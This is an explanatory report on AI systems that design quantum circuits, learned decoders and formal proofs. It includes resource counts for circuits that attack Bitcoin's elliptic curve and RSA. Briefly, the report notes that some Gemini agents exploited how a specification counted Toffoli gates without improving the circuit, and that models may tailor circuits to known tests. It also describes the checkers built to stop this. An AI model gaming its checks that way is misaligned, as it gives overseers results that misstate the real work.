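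Design skill could also shorten the work on chips, lasers and wiring, but the parts would still have to be made and tested. A new chip can take months to manufacture, and its defects show up only when someone cools and tests it. If better simulation reduced ten rounds of this to three, the project would finish years earlier. Better engineering can approach the physical limits on a machine's speed but not remove them. Ions heat up when a machine moves them too quickly, and a detector needs time to collect enough light from an atom to read its state.

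Testing takes time as well. To see one failure at an error rate of one per trillion cycles, a machine with 5-millisecond cycles would have to run one logical qubit for about 160 years, or 100 of them for a year and a half. With 1-microsecond cycles, one logical qubit would take 12 days. Researchers can estimate such low rates sooner from smaller codes and from the pattern of check results. A superintelligence might do this very well, but it could still miss a kind of error that has not yet happened.

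## AI systems that design quantum algorithms, circuits and decoders

Over eight years, many research groups together reduced the quantum computation needed to simulate FeMoco about 150,000-fold. In 2026, AI systems began to find smaller reductions of the same kind within days. Other AI systems interpret the error checks of real quantum computers, and one found the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.

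### Propose, check and revise

Most of the work on circuits follows the same loop:

1. Researchers describe what a circuit has to compute.
2. A language model writes a program that builds such a circuit.
3. A checking program rejects the circuit if its outputs are wrong. Otherwise it counts the qubits and the Toffoli or T gates.
4. The model receives the result and tries again.

The score is usually the number of qubits multiplied by the number of gates, and lower is better. A circuit with 1,000 qubits and a million gates scores a billion, and so does one with 500 qubits and 2 million gates. The score doesn't reflect whether gates can run in parallel. It also gives equal weight to qubits and gates, although early machines will probably be more limited in qubits than in gates.

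The loop works only if checking is fast. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (2026) notes that checking a general quantum circuit is QMA-complete, and impractical on a classical computer above roughly 40 qubits. But the most resource-intensive parts of many algorithms are arithmetic and table lookups, which a checker can run on ordinary bits. To stop a model from tailoring its circuit to known tests, the checker can derive the test inputs from the circuit itself, as Google's checker did.

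A model that optimizes against a faulty checker may exploit the fault. In *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*, Crichigno and Flammia (2026) therefore have an AI agent and a researcher build the checker before any solution exists. They test it on a solved case, published results and deliberately broken solutions, then freeze it.

### Claude's eight circuit tasks

In October 2026 Andi Gu, Alek Kemeny, Susanne Yelin and Mikhail Lukin, of Anthropic, Harvard and the neutral-atom company QuEra, posted *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*. They gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 plain-language descriptions of eight building blocks for quantum algorithms. The Vanguard USA reports that for seven of them, Claude's designs used both fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than the best published ones. The combined score for qubits and gates fell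 by a factor of 4.1 for a chemistry routine and by more than 9,100 for a decoder used in DQI, the optimization algorithm based on error-correcting codes. The decoder's qubit count fell from about 190,000 to 2,395. A reduction this large probably means few people had tried to optimize the earlier design.

The eighth task was modular inversion, the most resource-intensive step in adding points on an elliptic curve. Claude worked on it for 53 hours and produced a new family of designs. One uses 12% more qubits than the smallest earlier circuit but one-seventeenth as many gates.

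People wrote the task descriptions and the checker, and Claude then worked without human input between rounds. In early experiments it tended to stick to familiar approaches and doubt its own improvements, so the researchers had it develop several approaches in parallel and occasionally prompted it to think more broadly. The checker tested only samples of inputs, so a circuit that passed could still fail on others. Nobody has run the circuits on quantum hardware, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed.

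### The ECDSA.Fail contest

After Google withheld its elliptic-curve circuit in March 2026, anyone with a coding agent could try to beat it in a public contest. In *ECDSA.Fail*, Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) describe how more than 100 people and their agents worked on point addition for the curve that Bitcoin uses. Most of the people had no background in quantum computing, according to *Leveraging verifiable structure*. Every accepted circuit became public, and participants could build on one another's code and documented failures.

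| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,715 | 3.96 million | 10.75 billion |
| Best by July 26, 2026 | 1,151 | 1.30 million | 1.50 billion |
| The same, adapted to the full attack | 1,162 | 1.68 million | 1.96 billion |
| Later entry | 1,321 | 0.95 million | 1.26 billion |

The best July entry cut the starting score by 86%, to half of Google's 2.99 billion. That comparison favors the entry because the contest task supplied one of the two points as ordinary data, while the full attack needs a superposition of points. The adapted circuit allows a fairer comparison, and its score is about a third lower than Google's. It gave the right answer on 99.8% of 100,000 random inputs. The interfaces and counting rules still differ, so Long and colleagues do not claim a strict improvement.

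The contest is weak evidence about what AI can do alone, because people chose directions, compared results and decided when to abandon an approach. It is better evidence about whether secrecy can keep others from finding such circuits, since four months after Google's announcement a crowd of mostly non-specialists had published circuits that appear to need fewer resources than Google's.

AI systems have also worked on quantum circuits for breaking RSA. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) claims that compilation by a language model reduced the number of Toffoli gates needed. Gidney's 2025 circuit uses 6.5 billion, but he had accepted extra gates to save qubits, so the gate count alone doesn't show how much easier an attack would become.

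### Replacing tests with proofs

Tests on ordinary bits cannot check a circuit that simulates hundreds of interacting electrons, because the circuit relies on interference. Researchers have traditionally proved by hand that such circuits work. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write both the circuits and the proofs.

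The researchers, most of them at Google, write a specification in Lean, the proof-checking program. The specification defines the task and how to count resources, and leaves blanks for the circuit, its resource count and the proofs that both are correct. Teams of agents running on Google's Gemini 4 fill in the blanks. A separate program checks the proofs and confirms that the agents have not weakened the theorem, changed a definition or added an assumption.

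| Task | Earlier score | New score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing an arcsine | Over 108 million | 370,000 | Over 290 times |
| How fusion fuel slows a particle | 5.4 × 10¹⁵ | 4.6 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
| A light-driven reaction | 5.0 × 10¹⁵ | 6.1 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2 times |
| Energy levels of cytochrome P450 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 times |

Formal proof contributed little to the arcsine result. Agents using ordinary tests had already cut the score of the baseline, a 2018 design, about 260-fold. Lifting the restrictions that made those tests possible, and switching to proofs, lowered the score by another 11%. The P450 baseline was much stronger. It used spectrum amplification, the method behind the best FeMoco estimates, and Shirobokov and colleagues had first added other recent improvements that roughly halved the resources it needed. The further 2.5-fold reduction is arguably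 more impressive, because specialists had already worked hard on the problem.

The fusion task simulates an alpha particle and 218 electrons moving among 216 protons. The number of gates needed depends on the strongest interaction that the circuit must allow for, even in physically impossible arrangements, such as three electrons at one point of the grid. The agents found a way to keep those arrangements from determining the gate count. The whole calculation, which repeats the simulation 500 times, would take about 20 months instead of 15 years if its T gates ran one after another at a microsecond each.

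The agent teams shared verified results through a wiki and criticized one another's unproven ideas at scheduled conferences. On the three physics and chemistry tasks, once the wiki and conferences were both running, ideas from other teams accounted for an average of 39% of the savings (on a logarithmic scale). Some agents also exploited loopholes, such as the way a specification counted Toffoli gates, without improving the circuit. The proof checker could not catch this because the proofs were valid for the specification as written, so people and agents had to revise the specification.

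A specification also limits what agents can find, so someone has to decide which features of a problem to leave open. The P450 specification fixed how the table of interactions between electrons is compressed, although better compression has produced many of the past gains in chemistry.

### What a formal proof covers

Formal proof can make a known algorithm more trustworthy without reducing the resources it needs. In *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used agents to find the relevant passages in papers, turn them into Lean statements and repair failed proofs. The authors chose the claims and compared the formal statements with the sources. One theorem is that three attempts, with 6,190 logical qubits and 8.1 billion Toffoli gates in total, factor an RSA-2048 number with probability at least 2/3.

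The figure of 2.7 billion gates per attempt comes from Gidney and Ekerå's 2019 paper. For a 256-bit elliptic curve, Zhang and colleagues use a 2017 estimate of 126 billion gates, 1,400 times as many as the 90 million in Google's circuit. Their theorems therefore don't describe the known attacks that use the fewest gates. The theorems also leave out physical errors and error correction.

Another risk is that two correct proofs may be about different circuits. One could show that a circuit works, while the other shows that a slightly different circuit is small. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026) notes that agents can make this mistake when nobody reviews their work. Shirobokov and colleagues guard against it by stating both theorems about the same program in one specification.

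AI agents are quickly getting better at proving results about quantum algorithms and circuits. In July 2026, *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* reported top scores of about 60 out of 100 on two sets of theorems, and quantum simulation was among the weak areas. By November, Gemini 4 agents were proving that new simulation circuits were correct.

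### Learned decoders

A decoder has a simpler task than a circuit designer but much less time to do it. Its input is the stream of check results from an error-correcting code, especially the changes from one cycle to the next. A distance-11 surface code has 120 checks, so a hundred cycles produce 12,000 bits. The output can be a single number, the probability that errors have flipped the logical qubit.

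Conventional decoders use a model of how errors arise. A common type pairs up checks whose results changed to find the most likely errors that would explain them. A learned decoder is a neural network trained on examples where the right answer is known, because the experimenters prepared the logical qubit in a known state and measured it at the end. Simulations can supply millions of examples, and the network then learns from the real machine's data about effects the simulation missed, such as leakage or unwanted interactions between neighboring qubits.

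In 2024, Johannes Bausch and colleagues at Google tested an AI decoder, AlphaQubit, on data from Google's Sycamore chip. It made about 30% fewer errors than a fast pairing method and about 6% fewer than a very accurate method that is too slow for practical use. AlphaQubit was also too slow to keep up with a superconducting machine, which produces new check results about every microsecond.

Google's AlphaQubit 2, announced in December 2025, largely removed the speed problem for small codes. It can decode surface codes up to distance 11 in less than a microsecond per cycle on commercial AI chips. But Gidney's design for breaking RSA-2048 uses distance 25, and a full machine would have to decode more than a thousand logical qubits at once. Ion-trap and neutral-atom computers leave far more time for decoding because their cycles last milliseconds.

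Learned decoders have already contributed to leading experiments. Google used one after the runs had finished to analyze the 2024 Willow data that showed errors halving as the code grew. The Harvard-led neutral-atom experiment of 2025 also relied on machine learning, along with information about which atoms had escaped. Volodymyr Sivak and colleagues at Google also let a learning program adjust Willow's control signals during error correction, using the check results as feedback. This made the logical error rate 3.5 times more stable when the researchers deliberately made the settings drift.

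Better decoding can reduce errors only up to a limit, because the same check results can arise from errors that flipped the logical qubit and from errors that did not. Even the best possible decoder can only choose the likelier explanation, which is sometimes wrong. AlphaQubit 2 comes close to this limit in simulations, so even a superintelligence could not reduce errors much further by decoding the same data better. It might still make accurate decoders faster, or design codes whose checks reveal more about the errors.

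### From GPT-5's suggestion to a complete proof

AI systems have also contributed to the theory of what quantum computers can do. An early example is Scott Aaronson and Freek Witteveen's 2025 paper *Limits to black-box amplification in QMA*. A QMA checker verifies proofs that may be quantum states, and it has a small chance of rejecting a valid proof. Stacey Jeffery and Witteveen had found a way to make that chance doubly exponentially small, roughly 1 in 2^(2ⁿ). Aaronson and Witteveen proved that no method that treats the checker as a black box can do fundamentally better.

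They needed to show that the largest eigenvalue of a certain matrix, which changes with a parameter θ, cannot start out small and then stay absurdly close to 1 over a long range of θ. Aaronson asked OpenAI's GPT-5. Its first answers were wrong, and he told it why. Within about half an hour it suggested studying the sum

1/(1 − λ₁) + 1/(1 − λ₂) + …

over all the eigenvalues λ. If one of them is 0.999999, its term alone is a million, so the sum reveals any eigenvalue close to 1. It is also a ratio of polynomials of limited degree, which restricts how abruptly it can change with θ. Aaronson thought that he and Witteveen would have solved the problem themselves in a week or two. They had posed the question, recognized the errors and written the rest of the proof.

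The Aaronson–Ambainis proof, about 14 months later, reversed most of these roles. Turturean chose the problem and built a system in which many copies of an unreleased Anthropic model worked together. Some searched the literature, others proposed, combined or tested ideas, and some supervised the rest. The copies started from known results in probability theory, including an inequality by David Reimer, and looked for a version for fractional certificates.

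The system proposed the central inequality before it could prove it. It then worked down to simpler statements, proved some of those, and used them to prove the rest. The first complete proof, on the third day, showed that some bit has an influence of at least (variance/degree)²². When asked to take the results further, the system lowered the exponent to 11 and then to 7. Lean accepted each version.

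The three days exclude the time Turturean spent building the system, and the proof draws on decades of published mathematics. The model wrote the first draft of the paper, and Turturean reviewed and edited it. The physicist Jim Halverson audited the proof, and Phiala Shanahan commented on the Lean version. Blanc and colleagues prepared their version for specialists with help from Anthropic's public models and without payment from Anthropic or Turturean's company. People still chose the question, confirmed that the formal statement was the right one and explained why the proof works. One success gives little idea of how often such a system would solve other open problems.

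### Cheaper circuits and new speedups

None of the circuit savings described above changes how the resources an algorithm needs grow with input size. If those resources double with every extra bit of input, a 290-fold saving allows an input only about eight bits longer. Shor's algorithm, in contrast, replaced superpolynomial growth with polynomial growth, which no amount of work on circuits for older methods would have achieved.

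The clearest AI-found speedup of this second kind over the best known classical methods comes from Anthropic's quantum algorithm for structured lattices. The algorithm is far too slow to break the encryption standards, but it shows that AI systems can find new kinds of structure for quantum computers to exploit, as well as better circuits for old ideas.

A second search produced less certain candidates. In *Discovering New Problems for Decoded Quantum Interferometry*, Mazumder and Niroula (2026) looked for more problems like optimal polynomial intersection, DQI's best case. They wrote rules to exclude proposals with no chance of an advantage, for instance because the code cannot correct enough errors. A network of AI agents proposed problems and checked them against the rules. People chose which of the remaining problems to pursue, and the agents then built decoders and tried to beat DQI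 with classical programs.

Two problems survived. In the first, the quantum computer receives a secret key that makes decoding easy, while the classical programs receive only the public problem. This favors the quantum computer, but in the largest tests, with 14,000 and 20,000 conditions, DQI also beat classical searches that had the key. The second problem gives both sides the same information, and DQI's expected score was higher than the scores of the tested classical programs at 2,000 and 6,000 conditions. The classical programs had fixed computing budgets, and better programs may exist. The claimed advantage depends on new assumptions about hardness that few people have had time to attack.

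Mazumder and Niroula also proved that when the goal is to satisfy as many conditions as possible, standard DQI can guarantee a lead of at most about 21 percentage points over a single run of Prange's method on large problems. For 1,000 points and 100 coefficients, the limit is 16.8 percentage points, which is exactly DQI's lead on optimal polynomial intersection (718 of the 1,000 points against 550). An AI system looking for a bigger guaranteed lead would have to change the goal or the type of decoder, as the second candidate does.

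### What more capable AI could change

A superintelligence could shrink the machine needed for a given task by improving circuits, codes and decoders, and these savings multiply. If it halved both the number of logical qubits and the number of physical qubits per logical qubit, the machine would be a quarter of the size. But further savings get harder to find as circuits improve. One entry in ECDSA.Fail needs only 813 qubits, and 512 of those hold the two coordinates of a point on the curve. Unless somebody finds a way to avoid storing a whole point, a better circuit could cut the number of qubits by at most another 37%.

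The gap is much wider for scientific simulations. Shirobokov and colleagues expect early error-corrected machines to run about a million operations, while many promising applications need between a billion and a million billion. Even after the 12-fold reduction, one run of the fusion simulation takes about 100 billion T gates. Closing such gaps would require new algorithms or much better hardware, probably both.

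The same abilities could also make quantum computers less useful. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each posted an AI-generated paper claiming that an ordinary computer can solve formulas with three variables per condition in less than exponential time. Anthropic's includes a Lean proof, but neither paper has been peer reviewed. If the claim holds, an ordinary computer would beat the quantum version of Schöning's method on large enough formulas, because that method still takes exponential time. Those formulas may be far larger than any that people want to solve, and quantum search might speed up the new method too. But nobody can assume that a quantum advantage will last just because human researchers have found no classical way around it.

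Proven lower bounds, by contrast, apply to every algorithm that anyone or anything could devise. In their work on parallel search, for example, the Gemini agents matched but could not improve on the best published method when there was only one item to find. When there were several, they reduced the expected number of rounds by a factor of up to 1.22 for finding one item and up to 2.57 for finding them all. The square-root scaling stayed the same, as the lower bounds require for black-box search. To improve on that scaling, a more capable system would have to find and use structure in the specific problem instead of treating it as a black box.
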